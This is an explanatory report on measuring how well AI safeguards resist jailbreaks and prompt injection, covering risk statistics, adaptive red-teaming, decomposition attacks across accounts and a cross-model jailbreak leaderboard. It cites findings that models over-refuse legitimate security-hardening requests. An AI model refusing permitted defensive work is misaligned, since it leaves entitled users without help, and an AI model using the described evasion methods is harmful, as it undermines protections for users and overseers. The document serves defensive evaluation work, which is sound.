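Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this "adaptive bias". They found that the usual estimates were systematically and substantially too low for such fuzzers. When the estimate falls below the permitted risk, an engineer may still need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

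They proposed two kinds of correction. One uses only the data collected since the fuzzer last changed its behaviour. The other makes a separate estimate for each stored input that the fuzzer might vary, then averages these estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input. The second worked better in their experiments, and the first sometimes still gave estimates that were too low. In a 48-hour test in *STADS*, the bias also shrank with time, because the fuzzer made fewer discoveries and so changed its behaviour less.

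These corrections require knowing exactly how the fuzzer chooses its next input. Nobody has a comparable description of how human red teamers choose their next attack, which may come from a research paper they have just read. A developer can still use a Good-Turing estimate from human testing as a warning. If many families have appeared only once, the testers are probably still finding new ones, and it is too early to stop. A low estimate is much weaker evidence that little remains to be found.

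### Forecasting from a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

The methods so far record only whether each attack succeeded. A failed jailbreak also contains information, because a prompt that the model refused once might work once in fifty tries or once in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to predict how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger set than the one tested.

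For each test prompt, they measured the probability *p* that the model would give the harmful answer, and converted it into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. They then took the ten highest scores and fitted a straight line to them. If *Q* is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, the line is

log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* come from the fit. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger values of *n*. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory, which deals with the highest values in large samples, gives reasons to expect a straight line under fairly general conditions.

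In practice, if *p* is written as a power of ten, the size of its exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of working (10<sup>−6</sup>), and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance (10<sup>−4</sup>). The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so its size shrinks by a factor of 1.5 with each tenfold increase in prompts.

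| How rare the prompt is | Chance that it works | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |

In this example, a developer who tries 1,000 prompts once each will probably see no failures. Among 100,000 similar prompts, the most effective one should cause a failure about once in 60 tries.

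Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, used between 100 and 1,000 of them to make a forecast, and checked the forecast against sets of 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

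Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which a computer can calculate directly. This misses harmful answers that are worded differently. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, collecting at least 100 answers per prompt and checking them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were accurate there too, and were right three times out of four about whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

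Collecting that many answers is expensive, and a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of answers to measure well. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number with a technique called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. With *k* answers, the estimate is

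(1/*k*) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version).

For example, suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. On five small open models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to get about the same results. It requires access to the model's internals, so someone who can reach a model only through a chat window can't use it.

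*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need an unsafe version of the model. It samples from the original model but regularly shifts effort towards half-written answers that seem, based on the model's internal state, to be heading for a harmful ending.

Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer who has measured one wording very accurately may therefore know little about the next. But the team found that measurements from one set of requests could predict the average and worst-case risk for requests the model hadn't yet received.

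Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They applied Jones and colleagues' forecasting method to real user prompts marked as toxic, predicting how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050 others. The larger set was only about eight times the size of the smaller one, and both were random samples from the same collection.

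Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to the assumptions that scores keep following a straight line beyond the tested range and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that produce the worst results. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on these rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help.

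They propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly used the model's results on a small set of prompts to forecast its results on a large set, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. The method also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk did. If it works for commercial models, a developer could use it to make small tests more informative about ordinary use.

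### When somebody chooses the inputs

All these methods assume that future inputs will be drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Littlewood and Strigini warned that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that results from one environment don't carry over to another. Jones and colleagues assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and studied only adversaries who don't adapt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, and warns that this doesn't model adaptive or adversarial behaviour.

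Attackers choose inputs they expect to work, so a failure rate measured on sampled prompts does not predict how often they will succeed. Suppose one test prompt in a million belongs to a family of attacks that always gets through, and the safeguards stop everything else. A test of 300,000 prompts has a 74 percent chance of containing no member of that family. If it contains none, the developer can report a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, which is correct because the true rate for prompts drawn this way is 1 in a million. An attacker who discovers the family sends nothing else and succeeds every time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies failures as rare as 1 in a billion and notes that jailbreaks can make them significantly more common.

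A moderate change in the inputs weakens the bound less. If no prompt is more than *w* times as common in use as it was in the test, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of *w*, and the rule of three becomes 3*w*/*n*. Suppose students ask three times as many chemistry questions before their exams, and no other kind of question becomes more common. After 300,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound rises from 1 to 3 in 100,000, which may still be acceptable. For the attacker who sends only the weak family, *w* is a million and the formula gives an upper bound of 10. A probability can never exceed 1, so the test sets no limit on the failure rate for this attacker.

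A developer can still get a valid bound for one specified attacker. For example, an automated attack program might send up to 10,000 prompts per campaign and revise its attacks according to the replies. The developer treats each campaign as one trial and runs 300 of them independently. If none succeeds, the rule of three gives at most a 1 percent chance that the next one will. The attacks may adapt as much as the program allows within a campaign, because the bound applies to whole campaigns and not to single prompts. But the program must carry nothing over between campaigns, and both the program and the safeguards must stay the same. The test also requires up to three million prompts, ten times as many as the 300,000 single trials.

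*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a similar limit in software security. The Good-Turing estimate applies only to an attacker whose resources are no greater than the tester's and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. For AI safeguards, such a bound doesn't cover an outsider with a better attack program, so a developer who reports one should state which program was used, how many prompts it could send and what information it had about the safeguards.

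A developer can also count each person as one trial. None of the 183 participants in Anthropic's early bounty programme found a universal jailbreak. If they had been a random sample of possible attackers working independently, the rule of three would imply that at most 1.6 percent of such people could succeed with the same effort. Up to about 160 of every 10,000 similar people could then still break the prototype.

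## Why new attacks escape testing

New attacks escape testing for seven main reasons, and more testing would help with only four of them. With more work, testers can replace old lists of attacks, try the whole system in long sessions, check the version that customers will get, and search for longer. But they can't try every possible input, tell a harmful request from a harmless one with the same wording, or recognise a dangerous project from one innocent-looking piece of it.

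### More inputs than anyone can test

Even a very large test covers almost none of the prompts a model could receive. Twenty words, each chosen from a vocabulary of a thousand, can form 10<sup>60</sup> different prompts. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 3 × 10<sup>43</sup> years to try them all. Most of these prompts are nonsense, but many models accept prompts thousands of times longer.

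Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), goes further and argues that some prompt will get past any finite set of safeguards. Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, 2026) adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. The paper uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs.

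The argument starts with a policy that forbids some prompts, and assumes that prompts can be of any length. The policy then forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. Vassilev treats the safeguards as a checker, a program that confirms a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. For a forbidden prompt *x* and a number *n*, consider the statement

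every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits.

Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement must be true of infinitely many of them.

A program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement. Writing *n* into this program takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, or 30 bits if *n* is a billion, and the rest of the program stays the same whatever *n* is, so for a large enough *n* the program is shorter than *n* bits. If it output a prompt, its existence would make the statement about that prompt false, even though the checker had confirmed it. So the program never outputs anything, which means the checker never confirms the statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is true of infinitely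 many. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

This conclusion doesn't follow. The statement that the checker can't confirm is about the length of programs, whereas a safeguard only has to decide whether a prompt is forbidden. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "anthrax". The theorem applies because the policy forbids infinitely many prompts, but a simple word search blocks them all. The search program in the proof also has to go through all the forbidden prompts of a given length before moving on to longer ones. A program that can do this can already tell forbidden prompts from permitted ones, which is all a perfect filter needs.

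Vassilev's second version of the theorem covers real models, which limit prompt length. In one of its two cases, short programs can output every forbidden prompt, so the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied here because the checker doesn't confirm the statement, but since the statement is false, the checker hasn't missed a truth.

Chaitin's theorem implies that, for any given theory, there is a value of *n* beyond which the theory can't prove such statements. *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) showed that this value depends on how one numbers computer programs, and that for any theory a suitable numbering brings it down to zero. The value therefore doesn't measure a theory's power, as many readers had thought, and the limit in Vassilev's proof is no guide to whether one safeguard system is better than another.

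*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's work by adding policy compliance to the statement to be proved. For large *n*, no fixed set of rules can prove both that an output complies and that every program producing it is longer than *n* bits. Hasan infers that no verifier can certify every compliant output. But the claim about program length is enough to make the combined statement unprovable, even when compliance is easy to prove. For example, if a policy only requires answers to begin with "Yes", anyone can certify a compliant answer by reading its first word. A verifier's failure to certify a safe output is also not an attack.

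*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a different limit on filters. If a model can produce any text, a filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists exactly when the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm can always work out whether a text breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is not, because no algorithm can predict the behaviour of every possible program. Under an undecidable policy, a developer can still stop every attack by blocking more, but any filter that does so must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

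Filters can still work well in practice despite this result, because even infinitely many mistakes can be so rare that no user ever encounters one. And if outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, because the forbidden texts form a finite list. Amer and colleagues leave open what resources it would take to build or run such a filter.

Even if Vassilev's conclusion were right, the prompt that gets through might take a century to find or might produce a useless answer. Every combination lock can be opened by some combination, but people still buy these locks because finding it takes too long. In NIST's announcement of the paper, Vassilev similarly says that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find such prompts, and that defenders should try to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have.

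A reviewer can judge how much this problem matters for a particular product by comparing the inputs the product accepts with those in the test report. If the product accepts whole books in eighty languages and the testers used short English prompts, most possible inputs are untested, and ten times as many short English prompts would barely change that. Restricting what the product accepts would help more. If a bank's assistant accepts only twelve preset questions, a tester can try them all many times.

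### Lists of known attacks

A fixed test list can contain only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Developers often train their safeguards on the same attacks, so a high score may mean only that the safeguards have learnt the list. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, a 2026 paper on systems that watch for misuse, treats the set of harmful purposes as unknowable in advance, so nobody can give these systems a complete list of those purposes.

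Suppose a developer trains and tests its safeguards on a list of fifty attack families, and they block 99.6 percent of the attacks. Somebody then invents a new family that gets through 40 percent of the time. The developer adds examples of it to the training data and the test list, and the score returns to 99.6 percent. The same thing happens with the next two families. The developer reports 99.6 percent each time, even though every new family got through 40 percent of the time when it first appeared.

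Anthropic's first classifiers did well in its automated test, but after more testing Anthropic found that they were still vulnerable to two broad kinds of attack. In the first, described earlier, the attacker replaces dangerous words with harmless ones. In the second, called reconstruction, the attacker breaks a harmful request into harmless-looking fragments, hides them in other material such as computer code, and has the model reassemble them.

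If a test report describes its attacks as "known" or "published", or gives no dates for them, that is a reason to treat the score as a measure of how well the safeguards handle past attacks. The reviewer should ask whether the developer kept whole families of attacks out of training and tested on those. New wordings of a familiar trick are a much weaker test, even if there are thousands of them. More testing helps if it is used to look for new families, and attackers who adapt to the system are better at finding them than any fixed list. Rerunning the old list helps only to check that earlier fixes still work.

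### The same words for good and bad ends

Suppose a hospital's network administrator pastes the code of a login page into a chatbot and asks where the code is weak, in order to fix it. An intruder with a copy of the code can send the same request and use the same answer. A rule that considers only the text of the request can't help one and refuse the other. With such a rule, if 1,000 people send this request and five are intruders, the developer must either refuse 995 honest users or help five intruders.

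Some requests are also ambiguous in themselves. Vassilev gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. Requests to fix code are ambiguous in the same way, and one was part of the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in summer 2026.

Computer security has this problem more than most fields, because defenders have to understand attacks to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that language models refused defenders' requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded ones. Models refused 43.8 percent of requests for help hardening a system (closing its weaknesses before anyone attacks), 34.3 percent of those about analysing malicious software and 22.7 percent of those about assessing vulnerabilities. Users who explained that they had permission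 got more refusals, perhaps because the models treated the explanation as a jailbreak attempt. An attacker who knows this can leave out the explanation and the alarming words.

Testers can miss attacks of this kind even when they try them. A red teamer who sends the administrator's question and gets a helpful answer sees the product working as intended and has no failure to report. If an intruder then uses the same answer to break into a hospital, the attack will seem new even though the exchange was already in the developer's test records.

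In a report that overlooks this problem, the harmful prompts are typically obvious and the harmless ones are about cooking or homework, so almost any safeguard can separate them. A more useful report also includes requests that both defenders and attackers would plausibly send, and explains how the developer decided to handle them. Further testing can measure how many of these requests there are but can't reduce their number. To treat the administrator and the intruder differently, the developer needs information from outside the text, such as a check of who the user is, which is why OpenAI vets security researchers before giving them more help.

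### Harm in harmless-looking pieces

An attacker can also use a decomposition attack, splitting a harmful task into requests that honest users make every day. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who get remote jobs under false identities. They ask a model to draft a cover letter, then to answer some interview questions, and neither request reveals the fraud. In the paper's setup, the attacker combines the answers using a weaker AI model without safeguards.

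Decomposition removes most of the protection that a project's many steps normally give against jailbreaks. If a safeguard can't tell an attacker's requests from honest ones, and blocks 1 percent of the requests for each part, an attacker who needs six parts gets all of them 94 percent of the time (0.99<sup>6</sup>).

Six is a realistic number of subtasks to split a harmful task into. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents. A language model split each task into three to nine subtasks, with an average of six. To check that the subtasks looked harmless, the researchers gave each one to three guard models without the original task or the other subtasks.

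The obvious defence is to consider a user's requests together. This works if the service knows which requests belong together, but an attacker can spread them over several accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the service's records may then be no help in detecting the attack. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a three-part task. They might belong to one attacker who combines the answers, or to three unrelated users. If the service's records are identical in both cases, any rule based on them must treat the two cases alike.

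They also tested ten defences on 91 tasks, which together needed 365 distinct parts. To measure overblocking, they collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. A defence was allowed to block at most 1 percent of these harmless requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too much, including one that was given the correct part each request would supply. On families of tasks that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99 percent of the time with one attempt and every time within two.

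Sun and colleagues found one case that favours the service, in which the honest users who ask for such parts have long-standing accounts and attackers have to use new ones. The service can then be stricter with new accounts. But this advantage disappears when attackers can retry and learn from the results. A simple learning program whose only feedback was whether each request was allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for an attacker who used a fixed approach.

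A reviewer can check what the developer counted as one trial. If every trial was a single prompt or a single conversation, the test included no attacks spread over several accounts, so its score doesn't apply to them. A test with several accounts would expose the weakness, but repeating the test wouldn't remove it. According to Sun and colleagues, the developer needs something beyond the request records, such as reliable proof of identity, a cost for opening new accounts or control over how people use the answers.

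### Layers and long sessions

A safeguard system can fail even when each of its parts passes its own test. For example, code words got past Anthropic's first classifiers because those classifiers checked questions and answers separately.

Many gaps of this kind exist because a filter runs on every message, so developers limit the compute it needs by making it much smaller than the model it protects. The model can then interpret disguised requests that the filter can't. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that in an extreme case, no filter that uses much less compute than the model can close the gap. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of sealing a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. A model built for the proof opens the seal and follows the instructions inside. A filter that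 runs much faster than the model can't open the seal in time, so it can't tell a harmful sealed prompt from a harmless one.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behaviour is contrived. Their proof depends on unproven cryptographic assumptions and assumes a filter with no access to the model's internals. Anthropic's newer system uses the model's activations, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it. Anthropic found that this internal filter and the external classifier catch partly different attacks, so one layer can also catch attacks that another misses.

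AI agents, which use tools such as email and web browsers over many steps, create more opportunities for such failures. For example, a thief emails a company's assistant false bank details for a supplier. The filter for prompt injections finds no suspicious instructions, and the assistant saves the details. A week later, an employee asks it to pay the supplier, and it sends the money to the thief, even though the filter and the payment tool both worked as designed. An agent with ten tools can use them in 10<sup>20</sup> sequences over twenty steps, but testing each tool separately covers only ten cases.

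For some of these failures, controlling actions is more reliable than judging text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions without error if it observes every action and can stop each one. Requiring a person's approval before the assistant pays a new bank account would have prevented the theft. But if the harm is in text the agent gives someone, a monitor has the same difficulties as any other filter.

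A reviewer should be suspicious of a report that multiplies separate scores for each layer, or whose longest test session is ten steps when customers run the agent all day. Testing the complete system in realistic sessions reduces this problem. Testers also need access to the separate parts, as SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra showed.

### A different version

Developers keep changing a system while others test it, often because of what the testers find. OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's first findings. The changes made the model safer, but the earliest results were then for a version that no customer would use.

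Other differences are harder to notice. In the week before launch, a developer may loosen a classifier's threshold after complaints about false positives, add a tool, or rewrite the model's standing instructions. Suppose a classifier catches 99 percent of attacks in testing, and the developer then loosens it to halve the false positives. If it now catches 97 percent, three times as many attacks get through, but the published figure is still 99 percent. A mistake in setting up the test can have a similar effect, as a configuration problem with GPT-5.5 showed.

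This is the easiest of the seven problems to detect and correct. The report should state the exact model version, the classifiers and their thresholds, the dates of testing, and everything that changed afterwards. If the report describes "an early checkpoint" or "a near-final version" and mentions no later test, the reviewer should treat its scores as estimates for a related product. The developer can fix this by repeating the main tests on the final version and after each significant update.

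### A few weeks against everyone

A few dozen experts may test a system for a month or two before release, but once it is released, anyone can try to break it for as long as it remains in use. If 10,000 people each spend ten minutes on it one evening, they put in about 1,700 hours, as much as Anthropic's red teamers spent on its newer classifiers.

Those red teamers found no universal jailbreak. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which assumes the observer has no other evidence, gives the classifiers an even chance of surviving another 1,700 hours of similar testing, but only a 1 percent chance of surviving 170,000. Most members of the public are less skilled than hired testers, so an hour of their attempts is less likely to find a jailbreak. But only one of them has to succeed, because the others can copy the attack. Vassilev points out in NIST's announcement that when hackers find such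 a weakness in one company's system, somebody usually exploits it soon afterwards in other systems that share it.

AI makes searching for new attacks cheaper because attack programs can run without human help. If each automated attempt costs one cent, an attacker can match the 198,000 attempts in Anthropic's test for $1,980. Account limits raise this price, but an attacker can still develop an attack on a freely downloadable model and then try it on the protected one.

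When a report gives hours of testing, the reviewer should compare them with the number of people who will use the product and the time they will have. The reviewer should also check whether the testers had automated tools as good as those available to attackers, and whether testing continued after release. More testing helps, but doubling the hours of attack a system is likely to survive requires twice as much testing. Developers have some advantages in finding attacks, because they can start before the public does, run attack programs without account limits, and look inside the model to see why an attack worked.

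## Testing with attackers who adapt

An adaptive test lets attackers see how the safeguards respond and change their attacks in response. Suppose a shop's email assistant can issue refunds, and a tester tries to get one without having bought anything. A filter blocks the first email. A politer version gets past the filter, but the assistant asks for an order number. The tester makes one up in a third email, and the assistant issues the refund. A static test would have recorded the first email as blocked and moved on to the next attack on its list.

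*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks as a loop. The attacker proposes attacks, scores how close each came to succeeding, selects the most promising and uses them to write the next batch. A person can do this by hand, or a program can repeat it thousands of times.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some add warnings to the model's instructions, some train the model on known attacks, some filter text, and others use a hidden check that should fail when an instruction has been injected. For most of the defences, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, and succeeded more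 than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2 percent against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, but a program that searched for new attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time.

The table shows their prompt-injection results for agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search program had up to 800 tries at each of 80 office and travel tasks. The median number of tries excludes cases where the search never succeeded. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack.

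| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive search | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
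| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the search usually needed only a few dozen tries to get past them. PIGuard resisted the search best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

The fixed attacks never worked against GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, even without a defence, so they couldn't show whether any defence helped. The adaptive search succeeded 75 percent of the time without a defence and between 47 and 81 percent with one.

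Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. Together, the contestants broke all 29, while the program broke 69 percent. Three people tried all 29, and the best of them broke 75 percent. Much of the contestants' advantage therefore came from having many people with different ideas. In one challenge, contestants broke a system that combined MELON with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, even though only 0.4 percent of submissions succeeded.

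He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap between static and adaptive results in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They tested seven defences against six adaptive attacks on two small open models and recorded the success rate of the best attack on each defence. On one model, the average of these rates rose from 21.7 percent with static attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. On the other, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Some defences with low static rates failed up to 50 percent of the time against adaptive attacks. The static rates come from 420 cases and the adaptive ones from a "vulnerable subset" of 40, so part of the gap may come from the choice of cases. With only 40 cases, a measured rate of 50 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 35 to 65 percent.

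Researchers still publish defences with only static test results. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) report in *RAISED* that their training method cut the success rate of prompt injections against one model from 39.5 to 1.0 percent. They state that the attacker in their tests writes each injection without taking the defended model into account. Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had equally good static scores.

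Some designs may do better. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all their actions before reading outside material, because injected text can't change the plan and most of the test attacks would have failed automatically. Such systems suit only some tasks. In a study by He and colleagues, a model was trained to check whether each action follows from the user's request, and each of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it at most 10 percent of the time. This is better evidence than a score against a fixed set of attacks, although the same team designed the defence and chose the attacks.

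### Describing the attacker in advance

Before an adaptive test starts, testers should write down what kind of attacker they are imitating and when they will stop. For the refund assistant, the plan might look like this.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get a refund of at least $50 for an order that doesn't exist |
| Access | Can email the assistant and read its replies, but can't see the filter's decisions |
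| Knowledge | Knows that there is a filter and which company makes it |
| Budget | 200 hours of work, $5,000 and 50 email addresses |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the budget runs out, whatever the testers have found |

The attacker's goal should be something a grader can check. For example, a grader can check payment records to see whether a shop sent a refund, but people may disagree about whether an answer was dangerous.

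Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who can see everything inside the model, those who can see how likely it was to choose each word, and those who can see only its final answer. Smaller restrictions matter too. OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an attack program that improves through practice, but each attack may use only one message. The results therefore don't cover an attacker who spreads an instruction over three emails.

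The result has to include the attack budget, because the same set of attacks can need very different numbers of tries, and cost very different amounts, against different defences (*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, 2026). The plan should also specify whether the attacking program learns during the attack. *Red-TTT* (2026) compared a fixed program with one that updated itself after seeing the target's replies. With the same number of attempts, the learning program succeeded more often in every setting and got answers to some requests that the fixed one never did. The updates ran on the attacker's own computer, so a limit on queries to the target wouldn't have prevented them.

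The stopping rule matters because testers who may stop whenever they like can always get a clean result by waiting for one. If testers have a 10 percent chance of finding an assistant's weakness on any given day, they have a 48 percent chance of missing it for a whole week (0.9<sup>7</sup>). A developer who attempts a repair after each discovery and ends the test after the first clean week will eventually get a clean week, even if none of the repairs work. The developer should therefore report the whole test, including the weeks before the last repair.

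### Mixing people, programs and newcomers

Testers who use different attack methods can reach opposite conclusions about whether safety training made a model safer. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares a small open model with a version that had received extra safety training. One attack, in which another language model rewrote the request after each refusal, succeeded 98 percent of the time against the original and 75 percent against the safety-trained version. Another attack used the model's internals to search for a string of characters that would make it comply, and its success rate rose from 36 to 67 percent after the safety training.

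Automated attackers also tend to reuse the same few strategies. He et al. trained an attack program by rewarding it for each success, and it settled on two kinds of injection. Such a program can produce a thousand successful attacks of just one or two kinds. When the researchers also rewarded their program for using unfamiliar strategies, its attacks became less like its earlier ones as the run went on.

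Some testers should start without seeing earlier findings, because a list of known weaknesses encourages them to look for variations. If two teams work separately, the developer can also estimate how much both have missed. Suppose one team finds ten attack families and the other finds eight, with four in common. The second team has found 40 percent of the first team's families. If it has found the same share of all families, there are 8/0.4 = 20 in total. The teams have found 14 between them, so both have missed six. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the easiest families.

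Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human red teamers about every defence in the system. They also advise academics who design defences to spend some time trying to break their own by hand.

### What a first break costs

Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker with plenty of computing power could break each defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that testers should also report how much effort an attack takes, which computer security specialists call the work factor. They give the example of one model that writes a defamatory article when first asked and another that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. Both have a 100 percent failure rate within ten tries, but the second takes ten times as many tries to break.

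One measure of an attacker's effort is the number of calculations needed to reach a 50 percent success rate. One experiment tested disguises such as role-play against three sizes of the same open model. The attacks succeeded within ten tries 99 percent of the time against the smallest model and 94 percent against the largest, but reaching the 50 percent rate took 2.8 times as much computing for the largest. Part of this difference arises because the measure includes the computing used to run the target, and larger models need more calculations for every reply.

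The amount of computing an attack needs also depends heavily on the method. Against the largest model, the attack that searches for a string of characters needed about 18 times as much computing as the disguises to reach 50 percent. Testers should therefore report how much computing the most efficient successful attack needs.

When the attackers are people, testers usually measure how many hours they take to break the system, and the measure has to include those who failed. Suppose five teams spend up to 100 hours each. Three succeed, after 12, 30 and 85 hours, and two never do. The average for the successful teams is 42 hours, but the median for all five is 85. Adding more teams also shortens the wait for the first break without making the system any weaker. Ten teams working at once will typically find the first break in a tenth of the time one team would take, so a report should give the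 total hours worked as well as the calendar time.

Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that a defence could protect a system by making attacks more expensive, not only by making them less likely to succeed. But Nasr and colleagues don't regard a defence as truly secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can break it in a day. The right standard depends on what attackers stand to gain. Nobody would spend $10,000 to get one false refund of $50, but if the same attack works at every shop that uses the assistant, the attacker recovers the money after 200 refunds. Developing a universal jailbreak is also a one-time cost, so the developer of the system should compare that cost with the value of everything people could do with the jailbreak.

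### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, has compared models from different companies by cost. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500. The team aimed the attacks at 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then the promising ones on 24 more, and used all 72 only for those that still looked promising. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in one domain.

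| Model (tested June–July 2026) | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Skill made a large difference against the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. But the expert's attacks mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively. Their success rates across models and domains closely tracked those of the random attacks.

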